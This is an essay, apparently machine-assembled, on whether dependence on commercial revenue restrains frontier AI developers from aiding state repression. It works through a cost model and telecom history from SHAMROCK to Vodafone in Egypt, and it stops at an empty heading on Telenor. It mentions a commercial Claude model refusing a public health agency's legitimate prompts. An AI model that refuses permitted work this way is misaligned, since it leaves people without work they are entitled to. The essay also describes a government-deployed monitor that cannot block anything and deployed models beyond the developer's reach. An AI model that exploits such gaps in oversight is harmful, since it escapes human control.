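# Does Dependence on Commercial Revenue Restrain or Enable the Use of Frontier AI for State Repression?

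## What counts as state repression, and who pays for frontier AI?

Frontier developers are the companies and institutes that train artificial intelligence models that are among the most capable. Their main products are large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, which read and write text and can carry out long tasks on a computer. Banks, hospitals and programmers buy access to these models, and so do police forces, armies and intelligence agencies. A government could use the same models to watch its critics or to draw up lists of people to detain.

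Frontier AI models are expensive to train, and developers fund them in different ways. Some sell to large numbers of private customers, while others rely mainly on government contracts or public budgets. Some answer to a state regardless of who funds them. AI governance researchers disagree about whether developers that depend on private customers are less likely to help a government repress its own population than those that depend on the state.

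### Repression and ordinary policing

State repression is a government's use of surveillance, censorship, detention or violence to deter or punish political opposition or a targeted group. Political scientists have used similar definitions for decades. Davenport (2007), in *State Repression and Political Order*, a review of the quantitative research, defines repression as sanctions that a state applies or threatens within its own territory to penalize a target and deter activities or beliefs that officials see as a challenge. He excludes force against violent crime and theft. deMeritt (2016), in *The Strategic Use of State Repression and Political Violence*, counts coercion as repressive when it violates freedoms such as speech, assembly and belief, breaks due process (the fair procedure a state owes anyone it accuses), or threatens people's physical safety.

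Much police surveillance passes that test. A United Nations special rapporteur wrote in 2014 that targeted surveillance usually starts from suspicion of a particular person or organisation, almost always needs authorisation from a judge or a government official, and in some countries is independently reviewed afterwards. Human Rights Watch gives the overarching tests as legality, necessity and proportionality, and adds that people need an effective remedy when the state gets it wrong. These limits clearly allow a detective with a warrant to read a suspected kidnapper's messages, and clearly rule out an agency reading the messages of everyone who went to an opposition rally to find out who organised it.

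The line between those cases is disputed, and legality does not settle it. Davenport's definition does not require anyone to break a law, so a government can repress people under a valid statute. A later United Nations report on privacy found that many governments had passed or proposed laws widening their surveillance powers, often in ways that fall short of human rights standards. A buyer's promise to use a model only as the law allows therefore gives people roughly the same protection as the law itself.

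Bulk collection is harder still to classify, because it begins without a suspect. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may intercept the communications of very large numbers of people and search them later. But it ruled against Britain, partly because no independent body had authorised the interception. On this view, whether bulk collection is acceptable depends on its safeguards, a standard that anyone who thinks collecting everybody's messages is wrong in itself will find too lenient.

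Officials and their critics also differ over when a threat begins. In *Licensing Repression* (2015), Davenport contrasts a state that reacts to conflict with one that acts beforehand against people its political leaders have identified as potential dissenters. He thinks acting beforehand leaves more room for abuse, which is plausible because the state can then act on its leaders' guesses about who might cause trouble.

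Davenport's definition also limits repression to a state's own territory. An American agency that reads a foreign general's email is therefore spying rather than repressing. A foreign government that uses an American model on its own citizens is repressing them, even though the model is imported. AI developers make a similar distinction in their rules, sometimes forbidding domestic uses that they permit abroad.

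### What a language model adds to surveillance

Governments have long been able to collect more information than they can read. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time employees in 1989 for a population of some 16 million. Modern spyware made collection easier, but people still had to do most of the reading. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, gives government agencies access to a target's phone. Drawing on press investigations from 2021, the United Nations human rights office counted at least 189 journalists, 85 human rights defenders and more than 600 politicians and officials among the targets, from a leaked list of over 50,000 phone numbers. These numbers are large for such intrusive spying but tiny compared with a national population.

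A frontier model takes over much of the reading. An agency can feed it messages, bank transfers, number-plate logs and court files in their original languages and formats. The model picks out the people, dates and places in each record and checks whether the "M. Novak" in one file is the "Maria Nováková" in another, which older software did badly when spellings differed. It can then write a page about her and answer an officer's plain-language questions, such as which of her friends have recently turned against the government.

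An agency that wanted to spend one hour a year reading about each of ten million people would need 5,000 analysts working 2,000 hours a year. A small team supervising an AI model can do the same work and repeat it the next month. Labour costs used to be an unwritten limit on surveillance. An agency that could read only a few thousand people's mail had to choose whose to read, and the choice usually required some suspicion.

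Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related argument to the Pentagon in contract talks that began in late 2025. Anthropic held that AI makes possible forms of surveillance of Americans that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about them than its user intended, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). (The Department of War is the current administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Anthropic has an interest in describing its product as powerful. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also warned investors that authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states, though a company gives up little by including such a warning in a share prospectus.

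Language models still misread records and invent connections, and a false match can put an innocent person on a list. An agency that mainly wants people to be afraid may care much less about such errors than one that has to prove its case in a fair court. The government also has to supply the data the model reads and the officers who act on what it finds.

### Where a developer can set limits

A developer can restrict how its model is used through training, controls while the model is running, contract terms, and its choice of customers. The California court described the first three for Claude, and they differ sharply between the commercial product and Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies. Much of the court's account comes from Anthropic's declarations, which the government did not dispute.

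Training comes first, when developers teach a model to follow human values and intentions, which includes refusing some requests. These refusals carry over wherever the model is used, but they can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to enable the agency's work. A willing developer could make similar adjustments for a secret police force.

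Real-time safeguards monitor a model's traffic for harmful activity and sometimes intervene. They depend on the developer having access to that traffic. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. Once a model is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down.

That leaves the usage policy, the contractual rules about what customers may not do with the model. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce those two bans by technical means or see whether anyone was breaking them. A contract can still matter, because it gives an agency's lawyers a reason to object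 and the developer grounds to sue, but the buyer can press to change it. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits.

Choosing customers looks like the safest of the four, since an agency cannot misuse a model it never gets, but developers know their customers less well than one might think. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reported that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The company also disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year came from customers breaking its policies or terms of service. Outside experts suspect that much of this was distillation, in which someone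 queries a model an immense number of times to train another one. The figure is therefore poor evidence about repression, but decent evidence of how much rule-breaking a developer can miss, or at least keep being paid for.

All of these controls weaken or vanish with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without any continuing link to the developer. The developer cannot monitor traffic or turn away customers, and a skilled user can train the model to stop refusing requests.

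### Four ways to pay for a developer

Anthropic is a commercially funded developer because its income comes mainly from many private customers. It is unusually well documented because it filed a prospectus in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*).

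The Pentagon's direct spending on Anthropic is small beside these sums. In July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Spread evenly, that is at most $25 million a quarter, or about one dollar in every 680 of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. When the two signed, it would have been closer to one dollar in 56. This comparison leaves out what Anthropic earns from other agencies and from defence contractors who build Claude into their own products, so it understates the government's share of the company's sales.

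Anthropic has many private customers, but a handful of firms could hurt it badly by leaving. Fried counts nearly 2,000 customers that pay at least $1 million a year, and 250 that pay $10 million or more. But the five largest brought in about a quarter of revenue over the nine months, or roughly $8 billion. The three companies whose marketplaces handle so much of Anthropic's business also invest in it, supply it with computing power and compete with it.

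A contract-dependent vendor is a private firm whose income comes mainly from police, military, intelligence or other government buyers. NSO Group is the clearest example, since it sells its Pegasus spyware to governments and not to the public. However, it does not train frontier models, and the best-known AI laboratories do not get most of their income from police or military buyers. Evidence about contract-dependent vendors therefore has to come largely from related industries such as spyware, and it may not fully apply to frontier AI.

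State-funded developers get most of their money from public budgets or state investment funds. One example is the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, a government research body that makes the Falcon family of open-weight models. It can operate without paying customers, so it faces no commercial pressure either to restrain repressive uses of its models or to enable them.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, is an example of a state-captured developer, a nominally private firm whose decisions on sensitive matters the state controls through ownership, law or threats. Chinese rules require it to keep its chatbot's answers within the government's political limits, whatever its owners or users would prefer. Capture is a matter of degree, and it can also happen outside authoritarian states. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon raised the possibility of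 obtaining Claude without the company's restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the American government direct private production for national defence.

### Accountability or dependence

People who expect commercial revenue to restrain repression rely on market accountability, which is the pressure that customers, staff and investors put on a firm by leaving, protesting or withholding money. A company with thousands of buyers has a reputation to protect with all of them and doesn't depend on any one of them. Anthropic could give up $25 million a quarter with little effect on its finances, whereas a spyware company that refused to sell to the police would have no customers left.

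The opposing claim is that a firm that needs money will sell to the state or yield to it. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and Nolan reports that it has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Many of its customers pay by usage and have signed no multi-year commitment. A company in that position has reason to want every large contract it can get and to fear retaliation, meaning a government's use of contracts, licences, regulation or pressure on third parties to punish a firm for refusing it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that when the administration turned on Anthropic, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company in fear and confusion about being associated with it. Revenue from customers like these is supposed to restrain developers. A refusal may also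 protect no one if the agency can turn to substitution, replacing the supplier with one that agrees.

The case of Anthropic alone cannot settle which of these claims is right, because the company is unusual in more than its funding. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Trustees with no financial stake can elect most of its board, and after the share sale a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. When such a firm turns down a government, its founders' convictions may have motivated the refusal and its customers' money may have made it affordable. Telephone companies and cloud providers are a better test because they have plenty of private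 customers and more ordinary boards.

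## How can the same revenue push a company to refuse or to comply?

A company that cares mainly about money will weigh the customers and staff it would lose by helping a government repress people against the business the government could take away if the company refused.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the standard terms for this kind of pressure in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who dislike what an organisation does can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. A customer exits by cancelling a subscription, and an engineer exits by resigning. Either can use voice by signing a petition or writing to the chief executive. When people exit, the firm loses money or skill, but its managers may not learn why they left. Managers do learn the reason when people complain, though they can ignore it if they expect the complainers to stay.

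Neither works unless people know what the firm is doing. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays cannot see that a police force is using the same model to read protesters' messages. Employees have a better chance of finding out, although a classified contract can keep most of them from knowing too. Exit also requires an alternative. People who cancel ChatGPT, as campaigners urged users to do in 2026, can switch to a rival chatbot within minutes, but a bank that has built its software around one model may need months. Enough people also have to care, because a few resignations will do little harm to a company with thousands of employees unless they include the people who know how to train its next model.

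Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice. The customers who care most tend to leave first, so the firm hears fewer complaints. In one of his examples, dissatisfied shippers moved their goods from Nigeria's state railway to lorries. The railway got no better, because public money covered its losses and the customers most likely to complain had gone. Something similar could happen to an AI developer that gives in to a government in stages. Each concession would drive out some of the people who object, so the company would lose less by making the next one.

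### What boycotts achieve

A boycott combines exit and voice, since its organisers ask customers to leave and tell the company why. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) cites earlier estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. The rate for all boycotts is presumably lower, because obscure ones put little pressure on anyone. The concessions can also be easy to make. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition, a civil rights group, boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that Jackson considered a racial stereotype. Toyota withdrew it and promised to raise its spending with minority businesses by 35%. Nobody with power over Toyota wanted the advertisement to stay, whereas a company that drops a police contract has to disappoint the police.

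King's data cover American boycotts from 1990 to 2005. Religious grievances prompted 23% of them, racial discrimination 13%, environmental concerns 11%, labour issues 10% and product problems 9%. Sales to police forces or armies are not among these leading causes, so the figure of a quarter is a poor guide to campaigns against state surveillance.

In a boycott, publicity seems to matter more than lost sales. King found that a target's share price fell by nearly 1% for each day of national newspaper coverage, according to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, he said that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue, and that media attention predicts success better than the number of people who sign up. He also suspected that companies might do well to wait, because boycotts had become so common that the public could not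 focus on any one for long.

Researchers who study actual spending disagree about how much customers react. Danye Wang, an accounting professor, tracked store visits and card payments at more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020. Bad press about a retailer's social or environmental conduct often reduced its store visits by less than one a day, and the effect did not last, according to the Tippie College of Business in *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*.

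In *Consuming Values*, Conway and Boxell (2026) found a much stronger response to controversies that people had heard about. They studied 116 occasions when a company took a side on a divisive social issue, using card records that cover about 20% of American consumption. They used the political and charitable donations of more than 30 million people to infer who would approve of each stance. They then compared spending at each company with a prediction based on its own past and on thousands of other firms. When a quarter of consumers had heard about a stance, donors who opposed it cut their spending at the company by 12% in the following month, while donors who agreed with it spent 19% more. Both effects shrank over time but were still present a year later.

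These numbers give a rough idea of what a company might lose by helping a repressive agency. If half its revenue came from people who objected and cut their spending by 12%, and nobody approved, it would lose 6% of its revenue. Conway and Boxell treat the response as proportional to awareness, so if only 5% of the public had heard the news, the loss would be nearer 1%. Some customers may approve of a crackdown and buy more. The stances in the study raised revenue by about 3% on average at the same level of awareness. This is probably too optimistic for a company caught helping the secret police, because firms tend to choose stances that their own customers and employees like.

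Much larger losses are possible. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) compared vehicle registrations in counties with more Democratic and more Republican voters. It estimated that Tesla would have sold 67% to 83% more vehicles between October 2022 and April 2025 without Elon Musk's partisan activities, which means it lost 40% to 45% of its potential sales. Buyers had alternatives, and other carmakers' electric and hybrid sales rose by 17% to 22%.

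The food company Goya had the opposite experience after its chief executive praised President Trump in 2020. Purchases by supporters raised sales by 22% for about two weeks. Only 7% of American households already bought Goya products regularly, so few people could boycott them, while any shopper could buy them in support, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company’s Bottom Line?*.

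A chatbot subscription is more like groceries than a car, since it is cheap to replace and the neighbours don't see it. A bigger problem is that all these studies are about shoppers, while Anthropic earns much of its money from businesses. None of them measured whether a bank, for example, changes its software supplier for reasons of conscience. Boycotters can also pick the wrong target. Graphika's *From Consumers to Culture Wars*, a review of boycott campaigns, concludes that whether people boycott a company depends more on how its actions are interpreted online than on the actions themselves. A developer that refuses a government could therefore lose customers over a rumour, while one that quietly complies could keep them.

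### Selling the shares

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) argue in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that investors who exit by selling their shares rarely hurt a company, because the shares only pass to someone else, who probably cares less about the company's conduct. Selling hurts the company only if the share price falls far enough to raise its cost of capital, the return it has to offer investors who finance its projects.

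They calculated how much divestment raises a company's cost of capital from the share of money that socially conscious investors control, the share of companies they avoid, and how closely the avoided companies' shares move with the rest of the market. In the United States, these investors hold less than 2% of stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of firms. Other investors will buy the avoided shares at almost no discount because they move very closely with the rest of the market. Divestment at this level raises the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points, which is $440,000 a year for a company with $10 billion of capital. In Stanford GSB's *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, Berk explained that he got only 8 basis points even when he used a trade group's estimate of ethical investing that he considers far too high. Socially conscious investors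 would need to own more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

Berk and van Binsbergen think investors do better to buy shares and vote, which is voice in Hirschman's sense. Their calculation may understate investors' power over a private AI developer, which raises enormous sums from relatively few backers rather than from the whole stock market. A backer might get a promise from the developer by threatening to stay out of the next funding round. But Berk and van Binsbergen expect other investors to step in whenever a project looks profitable, and a backer with its own government contracts may prefer that the developer comply.

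### An illustrative model

A simple model combines these pressures. Its numbers are invented, and real companies would have to guess most of them. Suppose a government asks a company to supply its AI model for a repressive purpose.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| R | Commercial revenue in a year | $10 billion |
| a | Share of R that the company loses to customers if it complies | 5% |
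| S | Cost of losing staff if it complies | $0.1 billion |
| G | Value of the government contract | $0.1 billion |
| r | Share of R that the government can destroy if the company refuses | 20% |
| p | Chance that the government does so | Varies |

Complying costs the company aR + S, and refusing costs it G + prR. A company that cares only about money therefore refuses when:

aR + S > G + prR

In the example, complying costs $0.6 billion, with $0.5 billion from lost customers and $0.1 billion from lost staff. If p is 0.5, the expected loss from retaliation is half of $2 billion. Adding the forgone contract, worth $0.1 billion, brings the cost of refusing to $1.1 billion, so the company complies. If p is 0.1, refusing costs $0.3 billion, so the company refuses. The two costs are equal when p is 0.25.

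Higher revenue doesn't necessarily make a company more willing to refuse. If R rises to $30 billion while p stays at 0.5, complying costs $1.6 billion and refusing costs $3.1 billion, so complying saves the company $1.5 billion, up from $0.5 billion before. If p is 0.1, the same increase in revenue raises the savings from refusing from $0.3 billion to $0.9 billion. Because S and G are equal here, R affects how much the company saves but not which choice costs less. The company refuses if a is greater than p times r, meaning that it would lose more revenue from customers by complying than it expects to lose from the government by refusing.

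The size of R can change the decision when S and G differ. Suppose the contract is worth $0.5 billion, p is 0.1, and everything else is as in the table. The company then complies until its revenue passes about $13 billion, because above that angry customers would cost it more than the contract brings in. People who think commercial revenue makes developers independent have something like this in mind. Growth can also have the opposite effect. If G is $0.1 billion, S is $0.3 billion and p is 0.5, the company refuses while its revenue is below $4 billion and complies once it is above, because there is more revenue for the government to destroy.

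### How a government reaches private revenue

American law firms faced roughly this choice in 2025, when President Trump issued executive orders against several of them. Paul Weiss, a large firm with a lucrative corporate deals business, settled with the administration. Its chairman, Brad Karp, told staff that the order could easily have destroyed the firm, partly because it threatened clients with the loss of their own government contracts, Newsday reported. He also argued that even if the firm had won in court, the administration would still have treated it as an outcast, according to the text Lat published in *Brad Karp's Email To Paul Weiss About Its Deal With The Trump Administration*.

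Four other firms won in court, but eight more firms settled after Paul Weiss, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Is Standing Down*. In the model, p must therefore include more than the chance that a punishment survives in court. Clients may leave during the case, or stay away afterwards to avoid annoying the government. Some may want the firm to give in. The consultant Peter Zeughauser told Bloomberg Government that the firms that settled had also capitulated to Trump supporters among their biggest clients.

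The firms also differed in how easily they could lose their private income. John Morley, a Yale law professor, said in Bloomberg Law's *Trump War on Big Law Exposes Wall Street Firms’ Soft Underbelly* (2025) that the firms that settled had hired star dealmakers whom rivals could poach during a long fight. According to The Economist's *Paul Weiss and big law’s capitulation to Donald Trump*, over half of Paul Weiss's 300-odd partners practise corporate law, compared with one in four at Perkins Coie, which fought. Dealmakers who leave can take their clients with them, so r was probably higher at Paul Weiss. But Perkins Coie may have fought because it believed Trump would never offer it a deal.

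Frontier developers have portable income too. Anthropic's pay-by-usage customers could leave quickly, whether in protest or out of fear, so the same contracts raise both a and r. The company's reliance on cloud marketplaces is another weak point, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell to the Pentagon. A government that persuaded one of them to drop Claude might destroy much of R without contacting any of Anthropic's smaller customers. Foreign customers with no American government business would be harder to frighten.

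### Firms with little private revenue

For a contract-dependent vendor, G is nearly all of its income. Suppose a vendor earns $950 million from one government and $50 million from private buyers. Refusing the government would cost it $950 million before any retaliation, while complying would cost it $50 million if every private buyer left in protest. Refusing would be the cheaper choice only if complying also drove away staff worth more than $900 million to the vendor. For a vendor with forty government clients, G is only the contract of the government making the request, so it can afford to refuse a small client. It would find it much harder to refuse its largest client, or to adopt a rule that most of its government clients objected to.

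A state-funded developer has almost no commercial revenue, so R is near zero and the terms aR and prR drop out. It refuses only if S is greater than G, where G is now its budget. The government has no private income to destroy, but it hardly needs that threat when it controls the developer's whole budget. Researchers who are hard to replace could still push such a developer to refuse by leaving, but customers could not, because the developer does not depend on their money. Nigeria's shippers could not reform the railway for much the same reason.

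A state-captured developer may have millions of paying customers and still be unable to refuse. If the government can close the company whenever it likes, p and r are both close to 1. Customers who object to the company complying could at worst take away all of R, but the government would take all of it if the company refused, so commercial revenue gives the company no reason to refuse.

### What the model leaves out

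Real executives care about more than money. In the example with p at 0.5, refusing costs $0.5 billion more than complying, and founders who control their company could decide that a principle is worth that much. They could also believe that helping the government is patriotic, and comply at a loss. Legal duties can also push a company either way. A court order can force it to hand over records even if its customers object, while a constitution may forbid what officials are asking for.

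Threats to individuals do not scale with revenue. An executive who fears arrest, or fears for relatives, may comply even when G and p are both zero, and the company's revenue is no protection. Companies also have more choices than the model includes. They can sue, bargain over the wording of a contract, or agree to part of a request, and a partial concession may not be newsworthy.

Some uses never become public. The share a is then zero, and S is also zero if the staff do not know. Complying costs the company in the example nothing, so it takes the $0.1 billion contract even if it does not fear retaliation. An agency that expects customers to object therefore has good reason to keep the contract secret, and so does a company that wants to sign it.

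## What did telephone and telegraph companies do when governments asked for access?

Most telephone and telegraph companies gave governments the access they asked for, usually in secret and in one case for thirty years without payment. These companies faced the choice long before AI developers did. They earn most of their money from private customers, and security services can learn from their records who talks to whom.

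### Thirty years of telegrams

In August 1945, two US Army representatives went to New York to ask the big international telegraph companies for copies of the messages they carried. Military censors had seen this traffic during the war, and the Army wanted to keep reading foreign governments' messages. An official at ITT "very definitely and finally refused". Western Union agreed to cooperate unless the Attorney General ruled the plan illegal. The Army representatives then suggested to an ITT vice president that his company would not want to be the only one to refuse. ITT's president gave in the same day, on much the same condition as Western Union, and RCA's president was also willing to cooperate.

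These details come from Army records that reached the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, in March 1976, just before it published its final report. The companies' lawyers had all advised against taking part, but executives were apparently ready to ignore them if the Attorney General would protect the companies from the consequences. Executives also feared the communications workers' union, which had often reported minor breaches of federal rules and might expose a major one. The risk that staff would speak out seems to have made the companies secretive rather than unwilling, and only two or three people at RCA and Western Union knew of the arrangement.

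The companies began handing over telegrams that September and October, and the committee found no evidence that the Attorney General had approved. The companies remained nervous, and in 1947 James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, assured them that they would face no prosecution or publicity while the current administration lasted, according to a statement at a 1975 Church Committee hearing. He then failed to get Congress to relax the law against disclosing telegrams. His successor repeated the assurances in 1949, and there is no sign that the companies asked again.

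The programme, code-named SHAMROCK, passed to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the American government, and lasted until May 1975. At first, government staff sorted most of the messages by hand and picked out those of foreign targets. In the 1960s RCA and ITT moved their traffic to magnetic tape, which the NSA could search by computer. From 1967 the NSA searched for names on a watch list that included American peace and Black power activists. By 1973 the FBI alone had more than 600 people and organisations on the list, and the committee noted that many of the people were simply protesters. The programme had begun as a way to read foreign governments' telegrams but was now used to watch domestic dissent. The companies didn't know about this use, but the committee found no evidence that they had ever asked.

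Money does not explain why the companies cooperated. Snider's *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, a memoir by the committee's investigator, quotes the NSA's former deputy director as saying none of the companies "ever got a nickel". Company witnesses also denied receiving any favours and said they had acted out of patriotism. In the terms of the earlier model, the contract was worth nothing and nobody threatened retaliation, but the companies still complied because customers who didn't know about the programme could not punish them for it.

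Exposure led to hostile hearings and lawsuits. Snider had argued against naming the companies, partly because he feared that others would stop helping the intelligence agencies. But he later saw the relationships continue, with more lawyers involved and signed agreements.

### AT&T after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, two companies contacted the NSA to ask how they could help, according to a 2009 draft report by the NSA Inspector General. Staff at one had noticed odd calling patterns around the attacks and offered its records, which the NSA had no authority to accept. On 4 October President George W. Bush secretly authorised the agency to collect calls, emails and records without warrants. NSA staff approached three companies over the next few days and told them that participation was voluntary. All three agreed, which gave the agency access to about 81% of international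 calls into and out of the United States.

The draft does not name the companies, but reporters matched two of them to AT&T and MCI by market share. Scientific American's *NSA Spying Relies on AT&T's "Extreme Willingness to Help"*, a 2015 article by ProPublica and The New York Times, drew on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. AT&T had installed surveillance equipment in at least 17 of its American internet hubs, and from 2011 it supplied 1.1 billion domestic mobile phone records a day. The NSA spent $188.9 million on the partnership that year. Even if all of that had gone to AT&T, it would have been about 0.15% of the company's roughly $127 billion in revenue. AT&T had other government business, but the money from this partnership alone is a poor explanation for its willingness to help.

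Customers began to find out in December 2005, when The New York Times revealed the warrantless wiretapping. The next month, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of its customers in Hepting v. AT&T. Within a few months, Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, supplied evidence of a secret room in a San Francisco building where, he said, the NSA had equipment for copying internet traffic.

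The NSA continued to collect phone records. One of the companies, which the Inspector General's draft leaves unnamed, told the agency it was no longer comfortable handing them over on the president's authority and would prefer a court to compel it. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such requests in secret, signed an order giving the agency essentially the same power as before. The company's objection still had some effect, because the order limited who could see the records and required more reporting to the Justice Department. AT&T's customers did not leave in large numbers. Its wireless subscribers rose from about 61 million at the end of 2006 to about 85 million three years later, helped by its exclusive right to sell the iPhone in the United States.

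The lawsuit, Hepting v. AT&T, worried the industry more. In July 2008 Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which gave telecom companies retroactive immunity for helping with the wiretapping. A court dismissed the case in 2009 because of that immunity, so AT&T's customers never got a ruling on whether the company had broken the law.

### Qwest's refusal

Qwest, a telephone company with 14 million local customers in 14 states, turned down the NSA's request for call records. Its lawyers asked the agency to take the request to the surveillance court. According to people who knew about the talks, the agency refused because the court might not agree, and it suggested that Qwest's reluctance could affect its chances of getting classified work in the future. Qwest's management ended the talks in late 2004.

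Qwest had a financial reason to refuse. Federal law forbids telephone companies to disclose whom their customers call, and at the time regulators could fine them up to $130,000 a day for each violation, with a maximum of $1.325 million per violation. A violation could mean one customer or a million, so nobody knew how large the total fine might be. The earlier model leaves out this legal liability. If L is the expected cost of lawsuits and fines for complying, refusing is cheaper when aR + S + L > G + prR. Secrecy brings a and S close to zero, but L can still be large if the company's lawyers expect the secret to come out.

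Fear of liability also influenced other companies in the Inspector General's draft. Company F, an internet provider, asked for a letter from the Attorney General but declined to take part because of liability concerns. Company C was already helping, but in 2003 it demanded and received a written legal opinion and an order to comply. Company E is probably Qwest, since the NSA wanted its call records to help protect the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, which was in Qwest's territory. Its chief executive agreed to cooperate in February 2002, but the company refused after its general counsel rejected the idea.

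That chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, gave a more flattering account in court papers unsealed in 2007. He alleged that the government had withdrawn a $200 million contract because Qwest refused to join an NSA programme that its top lawyer considered illegal, according to Nakashima and Eggen's *Wiretap request sought pre-9/11*. He said the request came at a meeting in February 2001, more than six months before the 9/11 attacks. Nacchio had a strong motive to make this claim, because a jury had just convicted him of insider trading for selling Qwest shares before the price fell. He argued that he had expected secret government contracts to make up for weak sales.

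Nacchio's claim about the lost contract remains unproven. Government filings contradicted it, according to Law360's *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations*. It was also harder to test because the director of national intelligence tried to keep the contract information out of a related civil case as a state secret, according to Fierce Network's *Feds fight Nacchio info request*. Emptywheel's *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio*, a blogger's reading of the filings, concludes that it is unclear why Qwest lost the contract, but that nobody seems to dispute that the NSA asked for something Qwest's lawyer judged illegal. Even if Nacchio was right, $200 million was only a little over 1% of Qwest's annual revenue of more than $15 billion.

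Qwest's refusal only partly protected its customers, because AT&T and Verizon sold long-distance service in the same region and the NSA could get some of the records from them.

### Yahoo in the secret court

Yahoo, which needed no telephone licence, went further than Qwest and fought in court. A 2007 law let the government order American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant for each person. Yahoo refused, arguing that the orders would also cover Americans' messages and so violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches.

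The surveillance court ruled against Yahoo in April 2008. The government then asked for fines of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week that Yahoo refused to comply. The fines would have totaled about $26 million after four weeks and $7.2 billion after twelve, about as much as Yahoo's revenue for all of 2008. Yahoo began to comply in May and lost its appeal in August.

Yahoo's users could not reward it for fighting the case at the time, because the public did not learn that it was the company involved until 2013. The government's demand for fines became public only in 2014, when the court unsealed the papers. Yahoo could afford an expensive legal fight, but no amount of commercial revenue could have paid fines that doubled every week.

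### Iran, Central Asia and Egypt

Western telecom companies also dealt with foreign governments that courts did less to restrain. In 2008 Nokia Siemens Networks, a telephone equipment joint venture, sold Iran a system for monitoring calls along with mobile network equipment. In June 2009 Iranians protested against a disputed presidential election, and the government arrested large numbers of them. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had supplied the means to spy on them. Nokia Siemens replied that the system could monitor telephone calls but not inspect internet traffic, and that it had sold its monitoring business in March 2009.

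Iranians boycotted Nokia handsets, and one dealer told reporters that demand had halved within a month. This was about as direct as customer pressure gets, but it could not remove the monitoring equipment already in Iran. Isa Saharkhiz, a jailed journalist who said officials had used the equipment to track him down, sued Nokia Siemens in an American court and later dropped the case. In late 2011 the company said it would take no new business in Iran. Monitoring systems were a sideline that Nokia Siemens, unlike spyware firms, could give up with little loss of revenue.

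TeliaSonera, a Nordic operator partly owned by the Swedish and Finnish states, had much more at stake, because nearly a fifth of its sales came from the former Soviet republics, Turkey's neighbours and Nepal. In 2012 Swedish public television reported that its subsidiaries and associated companies had given security services in Uzbekistan, Azerbaijan, Belarus and elsewhere direct access to their networks. Direct access lets officers listen to calls or locate phones without asking the operator, so the operator has no individual requests to refuse. TeliaSonera said it had to obey local law.

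The chief executive resigned in 2013 over a separate scandal about how the company had obtained its Uzbek licence. In 2017 the company, by then called Telia, agreed to pay up to $965 million to settle bribery cases brought by American and European authorities. It also left the region, and in 2018 it sold its Uzbek operator to the Uzbek state and its Kazakh one to a company controlled by the Kazakh state.

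On 28 January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, the Egyptian government ordered every mobile operator to suspend service in selected areas. Vodafone complied. It said that Egyptian law allowed the order, and that officials could have shut the network down themselves, in which case restoring it would have taken much longer. Days later the government used emergency powers to send pro-government text messages over the operators' networks. Vodafone protested that this was unacceptable, but the messages went out. Customers could see what was happening, but those who were angry with Vodafone had no better operator to switch to, because its competitors had received the same orders.

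### Telenor in Myanmar

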